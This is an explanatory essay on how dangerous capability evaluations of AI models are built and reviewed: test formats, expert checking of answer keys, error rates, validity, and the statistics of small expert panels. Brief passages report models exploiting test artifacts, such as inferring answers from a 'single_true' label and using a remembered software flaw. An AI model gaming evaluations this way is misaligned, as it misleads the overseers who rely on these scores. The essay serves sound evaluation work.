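# What expert review can and cannot establish about dangerous capability evaluations

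## What is a dangerous capability evaluation, and what do experts do in it?

A dangerous capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or AI systems that carry out research and other long tasks on their own. AI developers run them on new models, usually before release. Independent research groups and government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, also run their own. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the tests, describes them as a key part of companies' published safety policies, voluntary commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

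Developers use the results to decide on safeguards and release. Several large developers have published safety frameworks, which name in advance the capabilities that would pose too much risk without extra protection. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that published it. It gives a typical example of such a capability: the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. If the tests suggest that a model has such a capability, some frameworks require specific safeguards, and others require a second assessment of whether the developer can responsibly release the model at all. Developers often hope to rule a capability out, but some have warned that their own tests no longer let them do so, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research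 Priorities* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied that model, describes four written tests of laboratory skill. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Astra's scores passed the cut-off on three of the tests, so OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution and kept the matching safeguards in place. One of the three passes depended on OpenAI's rule of counting refusals as correct answers, which is meant to avoid underestimating a model. On a 60-question multiple-choice test with a cut-off of 80%, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, but counting its many refusals raised the score to 90%. GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November 2026, received the same High rating, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement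 Tier* (2026).

Outside testers can also change what a company releases. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2% of requests in a hazardous task that earlier models had always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every time. Four days is a short time, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get too little time, information and access to the model for rigorous work.

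### The forms of evaluation

Written tests are quick to run and produce a score that developers can compare across models. Some are multiple-choice. In SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, each of 322 questions describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Other written tests require a short answer in the model's own words. OpenAI converted 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures to this format because it is harder and closer to real work.

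Open-ended tasks require a longer answer, such as a plan or a diagnosis. A specialist or another AI model marks the answer against a rubric, the written rules for what earns credit. Such marking is uncommon in AI testing generally. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 81% used exact matching to a fixed answer for at least part of the score, while 17% used an AI judge and 13% used human ratings.

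In an agent task, the model gets software tools and works through many steps by itself, and a program checks the result. One task in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is to write code that directs a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. The checking program tests whether the code runs, moves the right volumes of the right liquids, and incubates them correctly.

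In red-teaming, specialists play an attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model, without a fixed set of questions. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to probe a version without safeguards, using short, open prompts like those a non-specialist might try. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. Such an exercise produces an opinion, and OpenAI withheld the details for safety.

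Trials with human participants measure uplift, which is how much better people do with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. Researchers give one group the model, withhold it from another, and compare how the two perform on the same task. The Frontier Model Forum considers these trials and expert red-teaming stronger evidence about real risk than automated tests, but says they require more time and more specialists.

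### What the experts do

Specialists do seven jobs in these evaluations. They write the test items, check the items and the answer key, take the test themselves to provide a human baseline, write rubrics, grade answers, choose which skills to test, and set the cut-off score above which a result counts as worrying. Reports tend to call people who do any of these jobs "experts", but a virologist who writes an excellent question about a failed experiment may know very little about how attackers behave.

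For TroubleshootingBench, another of the four tests in the GPT-6 Astra case, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates in fields such as virology and genetics to write procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. They wrote 52 procedures and, for each one, three questions in which a realistic mistake makes the experiment fail. Other experts reviewed the questions, and 12 more scientists then took the test.

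Baseline groups are usually about the size of those for the rewritten short-answer test (19 scientists) and the Virology Capabilities Test (36 virologists). Scores are hard to interpret without them. When SecureBio ran the virology test, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 61%, which would look mediocre without the virologists' average of 22% for comparison.

Rubrics and grading require a different kind of judgement, because someone has to decide what a good answer contains before anyone can grade one. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report how they created the grading criteria, who the graders were and how much the graders agreed. If an AI model did the grading, they want developers to report whether anyone compared its grades with those of human graders or other models.

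Before any of this, developers choose which skills to test. They start from a threat model, an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, with what resources and against what obstacles. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists a capability only if there is an identifiable causal pathway from it to severe harm. Developers then consult specialists about the bottlenecks on that pathway, the steps where most people would get stuck. OpenAI hypothesizes that one of the main bottlenecks for a novice is laboratory work, above all tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down. All four of its tests for the High level rest on this hypothesis. Experts also help set the cut-offs, either through their own baseline scores or, on some newer tests, through a survey of 14 outside specialists.

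### Reliability and validity

Psychologists and educators have argued for a century about what conclusions a test score supports, and AI researchers have begun to borrow their terms. A written driving test is a simple example that illustrates them.

A test is reliable if its results are consistent. The driving test is reliable if a candidate gets much the same score on Monday and Tuesday, and if two examiners marking the same paper reach the same total. A test made up entirely of questions about parking signs could be reliable in both ways and still be a poor driving test.

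The parking test lacks content validity, which is the degree to which a test's items are relevant to its subject and cover it. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the concern as whether an evaluation covers the full scope of its subject "or only an easily measurable subset". Specialists can judge content validity by reading the questions, without anyone taking the test.

Testers call the quality they want to measure the construct, which nobody can observe directly. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. It depends on the construct in question, so a written driving test might measure knowledge of traffic law very well but the ability to drive rather badly. The evidence takes several forms. For instance, scores on a test of road knowledge should correlate with scores on other such tests, and much less with how fast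 the candidate reads. The idea goes back to a 1955 paper by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites them and proposes that AI researchers adopt the formal methods that grew out of the idea.

Criterion evidence, one part of that support, compares the scores with an outcome measured separately, such as the result of a road test or the number of accidents over the next five years.

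AI developers often skip these checks. Bean and colleagues found that 53% of the 445 tests came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 31% with a comparison to a more realistic setting. Their sample covers language-model tests in general, published up to 2024, so the figures may not hold for dangerous capability evaluations. In biology, though, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds construct validity "often unestablished", since success on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. Developers sometimes acknowledge gaps in coverage themselves. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), an assessment under Meta's safety framework, says its biology tests cover knowledge and experimental design but not other abilities that could help in real use.

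### Five claims

When a developer moves from "experts approved this test" to "this model is dangerous", or to "this model is safe", the argument passes through five claims:

1. The item is sound: the question is clear and the answer key is right.
2. The item belongs in the test: it is relevant to the construct and helps to cover it.
3. The grading is consistent: different graders would give the same answer the same mark.
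4. The score measures the capability: models that score higher really are better at the thing the test is named after.
5. The capability matters to an attack: having it would change an attacker's chance of success.

Each needs its own evidence, as a harmless question from a first-year biology course shows. Biologists use an electric current to draw pieces of DNA through a slab of gel, which sorts them by size. A student loads some samples, switches on the current and comes back an hour later to find no DNA in the gel. The coloured dye has drifted backwards out of the starting wells. What went wrong? According to the answer key, the student connected the leads the wrong way round, so the negatively charged DNA moved away from the gel.

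The item is sound, and any biologist would accept its answer key. It could belong in other tests, but not in a test of tacit knowledge, because introductory courses teach it. OpenAI wants the troubleshooting questions in its tacit-knowledge test to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience.

Suppose the item goes into a test of basic troubleshooting, where it does belong. A model answers that the current was probably reversed, but that the student may also have run the gel for too long. One grader gives full marks for naming the right cause, while another gives none because the answer hedges. The grading is inconsistent even though the item is relevant.

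A stricter rubric could make the graders agree, for example by giving credit to any answer that puts the reversed current first. The score may still fail to measure troubleshooting, because the question states the decisive clue, that the dye went backwards, which a person at the bench would have to notice unprompted. The same puzzle may also have appeared many times in the model's training text. Even a thousand such questions, graded with perfect agreement, might measure textbook knowledge instead of troubleshooting.

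Finally, a trial might show that people do rescue more failed experiments when they take advice from high-scoring models. The score would then measure a real capability, but that capability might make no difference to an attack. The attacker might get the same advice from a manual, or might lack materials or a laboratory. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, says, "An impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." According to the primer, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

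### Why biology leans on experts more than cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded. The test-maker hides a string of characters, called a flag, where only a successful intruder could read it, so a model that returns the flag has broken in. OpenAI has a test with 22 such challenges. GPT-6 Astra recovered the flag in 10 of them, and no specialist had to judge whether its attacks worked.

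Specialists still have work to do when a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. Astra got a perfect score on one public test of known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated, because in at least one task the model failed with the flaw it was given and succeeded with a different one that it remembered. In another exercise, Astra broke into a web browser after 29 hours. The computer could confirm the break-in, but it took experts to work out that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed 12 more hours to defeat the official version.

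A written answer about a laboratory procedure has no flag to show that it is correct. Someone has to do the experiment to find out whether the advice works. That can take weeks, and no responsible tester would do it for the most dangerous procedures. OpenAI writes in an article on laboratory research that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists can check ideas rigorously without physical experiments, whereas most advances in biology depend on them. Most biology tests therefore rely on specialists' opinions instead of experiments.

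Researchers can get round this when the procedure is harmless. Liu and colleagues ran their robot task in a real laboratory, where an OpenAI model wrote the code and a human assistant loaded it and passed back any error messages. Sequencing confirmed the correct DNA in all three attempts, a better success rate than in the simulator. They suspect that the model did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory it had to keep correcting the code until it ran. A machine check can therefore understate what a model would achieve with a little human help.

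The other way is to use measurements as the answer key. In one of OpenAI's newer tests, the model sees laboratory results for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and predicts the results for the rest. No expert has to say which predictions are right. The protein is harmless, but OpenAI uses it because it believes the skill could carry over to dangerous design work. The laboratory data cannot confirm that belief, which remains a matter of expert judgement.

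## Who reviews the questions, and how well do they catch errors?

Developers usually report that experts reviewed their test questions, but seldom explain how. OpenAI mentions "independent expert review" of the 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench, its test built from scientists' own laboratory procedures. It does not say how many reviewers saw each question, what qualified them, or whether "independent" means more than that they had not written the question. It also does not say whether reviewers tried the question before looking at the answer key, or what happened when they disputed the answer.

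OpenAI says even less about its 60-question test of tacit knowledge, which it made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The only clue is a "consensus expert baseline" of 80%, which OpenAI explains as "treating the most common expert response to each question as correct". This could mean two things, and an outsider cannot tell which. The experts' most common answer may have matched the key on 80% of the questions. If so, it differed from the key on 12 of the 60, and on each of those either the key or the experts' most common answer was wrong. Or OpenAI may have scored each expert against the most common answer, in which case the figure is no check on the key at all.

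Nonprofit testers also omit details from their reports. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that "a panel of experts" chose the pathogens for one test and the laboratory methods for another. It did not give the size of the panel.

Academic teams tend to disclose more about their own biology tests, though these tests aren't designed to measure danger. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system for carrying out laboratory work from flawed written procedures, which was tested partly on procedures with deliberately inserted errors. Five reviewers with doctorates and about three to five years of laboratory experience checked 20% of the test items in each error category. They checked whether the label described and located the error correctly, whether the suggested correction made scientific sense, and whether the rest of the procedure was unchanged. A sample like this can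 show roughly how common mistakes are, but any mistakes in the other 80% stay in the test. The reviewers also saw the intended answers, and it is easier to accept a plausible answer than to work one out independently.

The largest recent effort is BioEVAL, a bioengineering test to which 22 research groups contributed. Before any model took the test, experts in the authors' own group reviewed each question, and then a central team checked its clarity and answer key (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026, *BioEVAL*).

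### Bio-Probe

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes an exploratory test called Bio-Probe. Like OpenAI's test on variants of a human protein, it takes its answer key from laboratory results. According to the description Turner quotes, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, who ran the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model is unlikely to have seen these results in training. It reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

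Someone has to decide whether a messy result supports the hypothesis. The academic who ran the experiment knows it best, but may also be the most invested in the hypothesis. Unpublished results have usually not been peer reviewed or replicated, and the quoted description includes no mention of a separate check.

The test also has only 21 experiments. If OpenAI simply counted right and wrong predictions, a single bad result would move the score by almost five percentage points, and a model that was right about half the time would have a margin of error of roughly 21 points either way. The true margin could be larger, because this estimate assumes the experiments are unrelated. Each academic supplied three on average, and results from one laboratory may share the same quirks.

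The table compares these five evaluations. "Not stated" means that the description of the review leaves the point out.

| Evaluation | Who checked the items | What the reviewers knew | What happened to disputed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | "Independent" experts, number and qualifications not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI and Gryphon's tacit-knowledge test | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
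| Bio-Probe | Not stated (seven academics supplied the results) | Not stated | Not stated |
| BioEVAL | The authors' group and a central team, then experts from other groups for 40 items | In the later check, not whether models had found the item easy or hard | Left out of the reported scores |
| LabCompiler's altered procedures | Five reviewers with doctorates, for a 20% sample | The intended error and its correction | Not stated |

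### How GPQA's reviewers answered the questions themselves

GPQA, a 2023 test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry, had a more demanding review than most tests since. It worked like this:

1. A specialist who had a PhD or was working towards one wrote a multiple-choice question with four options, and explained the answer.
2. Another specialist in the same field answered the question, then read the explanation and suggested changes.
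3. The writer revised the question.
4. A further specialist answered the revised version.
5. Three skilled people from other fields tried it, with unrestricted access to the web.

The people from other fields were included to show that a search engine was not enough to answer the questions. They scored 34%, compared with 25% for guessing. The specialists did much better but still missed about a third of the questions. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) quotes two figures for the specialists' accuracy, 66.5% and 64.8%, each with a margin of error of four percentage points.

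A specialist's answer may be marked wrong because the question is hard, the answer key is wrong, or the wording allows two answers. The test-makers may also have asked the wrong specialist, since a plant geneticist and a virologist are both biologists but may know little about each other's fields. Specialists also make careless mistakes. In GPQA, they could report a clear mistake after reading the explanation, and discounting those mistakes raised their accuracy to 74%. About a quarter of the answers still conflicted with the key for some other reason.

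A second specialist makes it much easier to tell a wrong key from a hard question. Suppose that 5% of a test's keys are wrong, that specialists know the true answer 70% of the time, and that otherwise they pick one of the three incorrect options at random. If one specialist disagrees with the key, the chance that the key is wrong rises from 5% to about 14%, so the question is probably just hard. If two specialists independently choose the same alternative, the chance rises to about 47%, which is high enough that someone should check the key. This method fails if the reviewers see the key first, because their answers are then no longer independent of it.

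Deleting every question that reviewers get wrong removes hard questions along with bad ones. This is a problem for dangerous capability evaluations, which often test for knowledge that very few people have. SecureBio's World Class Bio test, for instance, has 96 questions on knowledge that SecureBio attributes to "a handful of world-class experts". Only those experts could reliably correct the answer key, and one of them may have written the question.

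### Errors that survived review

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions released in 2025, is the best-known case of expert review missing errors in an answer key. In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for biology, audited the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. FutureHouse first ran an AI agent that searches the scientific literature, and specialists then checked 150 questions. They concluded that published research directly contradicted the answer key on 29% of the 150 questions and supported it on 51%. The remaining answers depended on assumptions or details that reasonable experts could dispute. FutureHouse partly blamed the original review instructions, which did not require reviewers to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

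The exam's creators responded with their own expert review, covering biology, chemistry and health, and put the figure at about 18%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because FutureHouse counted conflicts with published papers, which can be wrong too, while the creators counted disagreements among their reviewers. Even the lower figure is very high for a test on which developers compare models by a few percentage points.

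The exam's physics questions had problems as well. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on them rose from 47% to 79% after specialists excluded flawed questions and corrected the grading. In three other physics tests, specialists examined 152 cases and attributed 148 to the test or its grader and only four to the model. In two of those three tests, the main problem was a rule-based program that marked good answers wrong, rather than errors in the answer key.

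In biology, the BioEVAL team had 40 of its 380 multiple-choice questions reviewed again after models had taken the test. It chose the questions that models had found easiest and hardest, and gave them to experts from other research groups without saying which were which. The experts flagged 21 of the 40 for revision or removal, although all of them had passed both earlier checks. That proportion cannot be applied to the whole test, because the easiest and hardest questions are the most likely to have something wrong with them. But the 21 alone make up 5.5% of the 380, and the other 340 questions never had this extra review. Ye and colleagues left the flagged questions out of their results.

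Some biology questions do not have one right answer. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a manual review of BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. Some of its questions asked for a result "across all comparisons", which could mean the genes that appear in every comparison or those that appear in any. In some other tasks, rerunning the analysis produced a different top result from the one in the answer key. The report proposes sorting the questions into those that deserve strict marking, those that need several accepted answers or a range, and those whose quality is in doubt.

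None of these biology audits gives an overall error rate for a test, which would require a random sample. *SALUS* (2026) reports one for a popular test outside biology, in which models turn plain-English questions into database queries. A manual review of 200 randomly chosen tasks found errors in 68 (34%). The test's maintainers had meanwhile done their own manual review and issued an update, which changed 21 of the 68 faulty tasks and left the other 47 unchanged. So even a second review by people who know the test well can miss most of its errors.

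Subject specialists are also poorly placed to notice errors outside their subject. OpenAI recently retired a test in which the model had to pick the proteins that bind to a target from sets of five candidates. The model was not supposed to know that every set had exactly one correct answer. OpenAI read transcripts of the model's work and found that some versions had inferred this from a software label containing the phrase "single_true". A biologist could have approved every protein without seeing that label.

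OpenAI retired another test because its answer key consisted of predictions from an older AI model. OpenAI expected that, as newer models improved, real skill would become harder to tell from imitation of the older model's mistakes.

### What a 10% error rate does to a score

If the answer key for a test of 100 multiple-choice questions has ten wrong answers, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90, because it gets no credit for its correct answers to those ten questions.

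Now take a weaker model that answers 95% of the questions correctly. When it is wrong, it picks one of the three wrong options at random. It earns 85.5 points on the 90 sound questions and about 0.2 on the others, where it occasionally stumbles on the option that the key wrongly favours. Its score is about 86. In general, if *p* is the share of questions that a model truly gets right,

score = 90*p* + 10(1 − *p*)/3.

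Wrong answer keys lower the scores of the best models most. A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 47%, a loss of three points, while a perfect model loses ten. Wrong keys therefore narrow the differences between the best models' scores and make these models look weaker than they are, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a safety test. If a developer sets a cut-off of 80% on this test, a model needs a true accuracy of about 88% to reach it.

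When a model scores near the top of a test, most of the answers marked wrong are due to errors in the test. Out of 100 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 98% would have about 12 marked wrong, ten of them because of errors in the answer key. A developer who studied those 12 to find out what the model cannot do would learn very little. Scores may also level off at around 90%, and people may mistake this for a limit of the technology.

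The ranking of the models can also change. Suppose a model gets only 92% of the sound questions right but agrees with the answer key on all ten bad ones. It scores 93 and beats the model that knows everything. This could happen if the key had leaked into the model's training text, or if the model had learned the same misconceptions as the question writers.

Ten percent is not extreme. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how well models reason about statistics, found wrong answer keys for two of the 25 multiple-choice questions (8%) on a high-school statistics exam. The researchers found them by rechecking every question on which at most one model's answer matched the key. This method takes little work and any developer could use it, but it cannot find a wrong key that the models agree with.

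Tests that give credit only when every choice is correct are even more vulnerable to errors in the answer key. Suppose each question has seven statements to mark true or false, and 2% of the markings in the key are wrong. About 13% of the questions would then have at least one error in their key. The Virology Capabilities Test uses this format, though nothing suggests that it has that error rate.

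### What developers keep secret

Outsiders can't audit questions they can't see. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, looked at the biological evaluations of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They found that the publicly described tests at least came with sample questions that readers could analyse. For most of the other tests, Ho and Berg could do little more than take the companies' word. As far as they knew, four of the eight companies had not released any information on whether they ran such evaluations.

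Their main example comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which includes a trial of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds of concern at five times that score, or 125%. That could make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic published neither the range of possible scores nor the rubric.

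Developers have real reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing the rubric for a question about weapons could reveal the answer. OpenAI withheld its two pandemic experts' findings on GPT-6.2 Astra for a similar reason. Published questions can also end up in training text, which ruins them as a test.

But Ho and Berg point out that the hazard does not explain everything developers leave out. The range of possible scores would not help anyone build a weapon, nor would an account of how hard the testers tried to get the best out of the model. They also note that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions.

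A developer could safely publish most facts about its expert review, including the number of reviewers for each question, their fields and years of experience, whether they answered before seeing the answer key, and how many questions they changed or threw out. It could also have new specialists answer a random sample of the questions and publish the share of answer keys they rejected. For the most sensitive tests, it might need to withhold the reviewers' names and exact specialities, because a list of people who know a dangerous technique is sensitive. OpenAI's account of the "single_true" label shows that a company can describe a flaw in a biology test in some detail without revealing any dangerous biology.

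### Outside vetting

Where publication is too risky, a developer can show the material to a few outsiders in confidence. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls one version of this a methodology review. The assessors study the test's design rather than running it again. They ask whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. They also look for gaps in coverage and check the scoring and statistics. They need the test specifications and rubrics, and must understand both measurement and the field in question.

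The Frontier Model Forum thinks such a review is most useful early on, while the developer can still change the design. It also says a review on paper cannot catch problems that appear only when the test runs, so such a review would probably have missed OpenAI's telltale label. To catch those problems, an assessor has to repeat the test, which takes more time and much closer access to the model. According to the Forum, few organisations can do either job well enough, and there are no agreed technical standards for them to follow.

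More often, outside assessors bring their own tests. For GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio took OpenAI's suggestions on how to get the best performance out of the model but kept control of its methods. It also reviewed its own assessment against AEF-1, a standard for transparent independent testing. One of its tests was a new version of the Virology Capabilities Test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, such as spotting the right answer from its wording. The model scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts had not contributed much to its score. This kind of work provides a second measurement of the model but does not establish whether the answer keys in OpenAI's own tests are right.

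Developers' written policies do little to require outside checks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. SaferAI's raters found independent oversight "largely absent", and seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The raters assessed the companies' written promises, so a company may well check its tests more carefully than its score suggests.

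## What does it show when a small panel calls a question relevant?

A question can have the right answer key and still not belong in the test, like the question about the backwards gel in a test of tacit knowledge. To decide which questions belong, test developers usually ask a few specialists to rate each one for relevance. Psychologists, educators and nursing researchers have done this for decades and have standard formulas for turning the ratings into a number. AI developers could use the same formulas on any test whose reviewers rated the questions separately. If developers published the number of reviewers, outsiders could check the results too.

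### From votes to a number

The content validity ratio dates from 1975, when C. H. Lawshe proposed it as a way to check how well a test for a job matched the job itself. Ayre and Scally (2014), in *Critical values for Lawshe’s content validity ratio*, describe the procedure. Each member of the panel calls an item "essential", "useful, but not essential" or "not necessary". If *N* people are on the panel and *n*ₑ of them choose "essential", then

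content validity ratio = (*n*ₑ − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

When four of five experts choose "essential", the ratio is (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.60. The ratio ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when exactly half the panel chooses "essential" and positive when a majority does.

The content validity index is simpler. Experts rate each item on a four-point scale from "not relevant" to "very relevant", and the index is the share who give it a 3 or a 4. If four out of five experts do, the index is 0.80. "Relevant" is an easier standard to meet than "essential", and probably a fairer one for most AI tests. Hardly any question in a 60-question test is essential, because the developer could replace it with a similar one.

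Some of this agreement could be luck. Polit, Beck and Owen (2007), in *Is the CVI an acceptable indicator of content validity?*, therefore proposed a correction called modified kappa. It starts from the probability that exactly *A* of *N* experts would vote for an item if they all tossed coins:

*P*c = [*N*! / (*A*!(*N* − *A*)!)] × 0.5^*N*

modified kappa = (index − *P*c) / (1 − *P*c)

For four votes out of five, the index is 0.80, *P*c is 5/32, or about 0.16, and modified kappa is (0.80 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.76. Polit, Beck and Owen suggest that an index of 0.78 or more, from at least three experts, could count as evidence of good content validity, so four votes out of five would meet their threshold.

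Modified kappa's correction for chance has no effect on a unanimous vote, even in a small panel, where unanimity by luck is most likely. When every expert votes for an item, the index is 1, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and modified kappa is also 1. Two experts who toss coins will both vote for an item a quarter of the time, and the item will get a perfect score each time. *Arabic translation, cultural adaptation, and preliminary validation of the International Olympic Committee Medical Report of Injury and Illness form* reports using a panel of two because few Arabic speakers had the right expertise. The researchers warn that figures from so small a panel may be unstable and inflated. They recommend larger panels and modified kappa for future work, but modified kappa would not have lowered the score of any item that both experts approved.

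Developers often also want one number for the whole test. Polit and Beck (2006), in *The content validity index*, found that nursing researchers calculated this number in two ways, often without saying which. Some averaged the items' scores, while others took the share of items that every expert approved. The two methods can give very different results. *Psychometric properties of the Korean version of the Health Literacy on Social Determinants of Health Questionnaire* reports an average score of 0.83 from ten experts rating 33 items, and calls it acceptable. Only four items were approved by all ten experts, so the stricter method would have given 0.12.

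### How many votes are enough?

Lawshe's paper included a table of the lowest ratio an item needs, at each panel size, to show more agreement than chance would produce. A colleague, Lowell Schipper, had calculated the table, but the paper did not explain how, and both men had died by the time other researchers tried to find out. In 2012 one group tried to reconstruct the method but misread the output of a spreadsheet function, so its exact calculation came out one vote too low at every panel size. Ayre and Scally redid the work and found that Schipper's table was almost entirely right.

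Their own table uses exact probabilities. For each panel size, it gives the smallest number of votes that experts tossing coins would reach no more than 5% of the time. A panel of five must be unanimous, which happens by chance with probability 1/32, or 0.031. A panel of ten needs nine votes (probability 0.011), and a panel of 20 needs 15. Because votes come in whole numbers, a larger panel sometimes has to reach a higher percentage. Ten votes are enough on a panel of 13, but a panel of 14 needs 11.

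This conflicts with the 0.78 rule. Four votes out of five satisfy that rule, but five people voting by coin toss would produce at least four votes about 19% of the time. In the Korean questionnaire, eight items received eight votes out of ten. The study classed their validity as excellent, but all eight fall one vote short of the minimum in Ayre and Scally's table. Only 17 of the 33 items would have met that minimum. The study kept all 33, including one that only half of the experts had approved.

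Even requiring unanimous approval lets some irrelevant questions through. If five reviewers rated 100 irrelevant questions by tossing coins, about three would get unanimous approval. Real experts may well err towards approval, because a developer usually sends them questions it already believes are relevant, and busy reviewers may approve a question unless they see a reason to object. If each of five reviewers independently approved irrelevant questions 80% of the time, about a third of those questions would get unanimous approval.

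Requiring unanimity also rejects many good questions. Suppose 90% of qualified experts would approve a question. Five experts chosen at random would all approve it only 59% of the time. On a panel of ten, at least nine would approve it 74% of the time. The larger panel therefore keeps more good questions, and it is also less likely to pass a bad one if its members decide by coin toss.

### What a unanimous vote leaves open

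Doing better than a coin flip is a low standard. A developer would rather know an item's true approval rate, which is the share of all suitably qualified experts who would call it relevant. A few votes are very weak evidence of that rate. If only 37% of experts would approve an item, three chosen at random would still all approve it about 5% of the time, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is roughly 0.05. By the usual 5% threshold, then, a unanimous panel of three is compatible with an approval rate as low as 37%, and a unanimous panel of five with a rate as low as 55%.

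The table gives the same calculation for several votes. For simplicity, it treats "essential" and "relevant" as the same vote.

| Votes | Content validity ratio | Content validity index | Modified kappa | Chance of at least this many votes from coin tosses | Lowest compatible approval rate (one-sided 95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 37% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 18.8% | 34% |
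| 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.1% | 55% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 5.5% | 49% |
| 9 of 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.1% | 61% |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.1% | 74% |

An item with three votes out of three gets a perfect score on all three measures, while an item with nine votes out of ten does not, even though nine out of ten is much better evidence.

*Do Loss Aversion and the Ownership Effect Bias Content Validation Procedures?* (Svihla and Gallup, 2021) cites Beckstead's 2009 paper *Content validity is naught* for the concern that decisions based on so few experts are imprecise. Polit, Beck and Owen defend the index mainly on practical grounds. It is easy to calculate and understand, and it provides information on single items as well as the whole test. It also measures agreement that an item is relevant, rather than agreement of any kind, so an item that five experts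 all reject scores zero even though they agree perfectly.

An index of a small panel's relevance ratings is more useful for finding bad questions than for certifying good ones. If three of five specialists call a question irrelevant, the developer has good reason to look at it again, and the specialists can explain their objections. If all five approve, the developer has learned only that the question has no obvious problem.

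All these calculations assume that the experts judge independently, but they often don't. They may have trained in the same laboratories, read the same papers or worked with the person who wrote the questions. These connections are a problem if they lead the experts to make the same mistakes, though agreement does no harm when the experts are all correct.

The loss of information is easy to calculate. Suppose each expert's rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The average of *n* ratings then has an error variance of σ²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*. This is the variance that a smaller number of independent experts would give:

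effective number of experts = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With a correlation of 0.5, five experts provide as much information as about 1.7 independent ones. Adding more experts of the same kind barely helps, since even a hundred would provide slightly less information than two independent experts.

Suppose the five experts on the coin-tossing panel all follow the same hunch on half of the irrelevant questions, and that hunch is as likely to be "yes" as "no". On the other half, each expert tosses a separate coin. Their votes then have a correlation of 0.5, and they unanimously approve about 27 in 100 irrelevant questions, compared with about three in 100 if they always tossed separate coins. The 0.5 is only an illustration. A developer could estimate the real correlation by giving the experts questions it already knew to be irrelevant and checking how often they wrongly approved the same ones.

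The way developers run a review can make the experts' ratings more dependent on each other. *Ensuring content validity of psychological and educational tests* (Beck, 2020) describes panels that meet and discuss their ratings until they reach a consensus or take a majority vote. Discussion can help, because one expert may notice a flaw that the others missed. But if five experts talk until they agree, their agreement can't be counted as five independent judgments. Developers can address this by collecting everyone's ratings before the discussion starts and reporting those.

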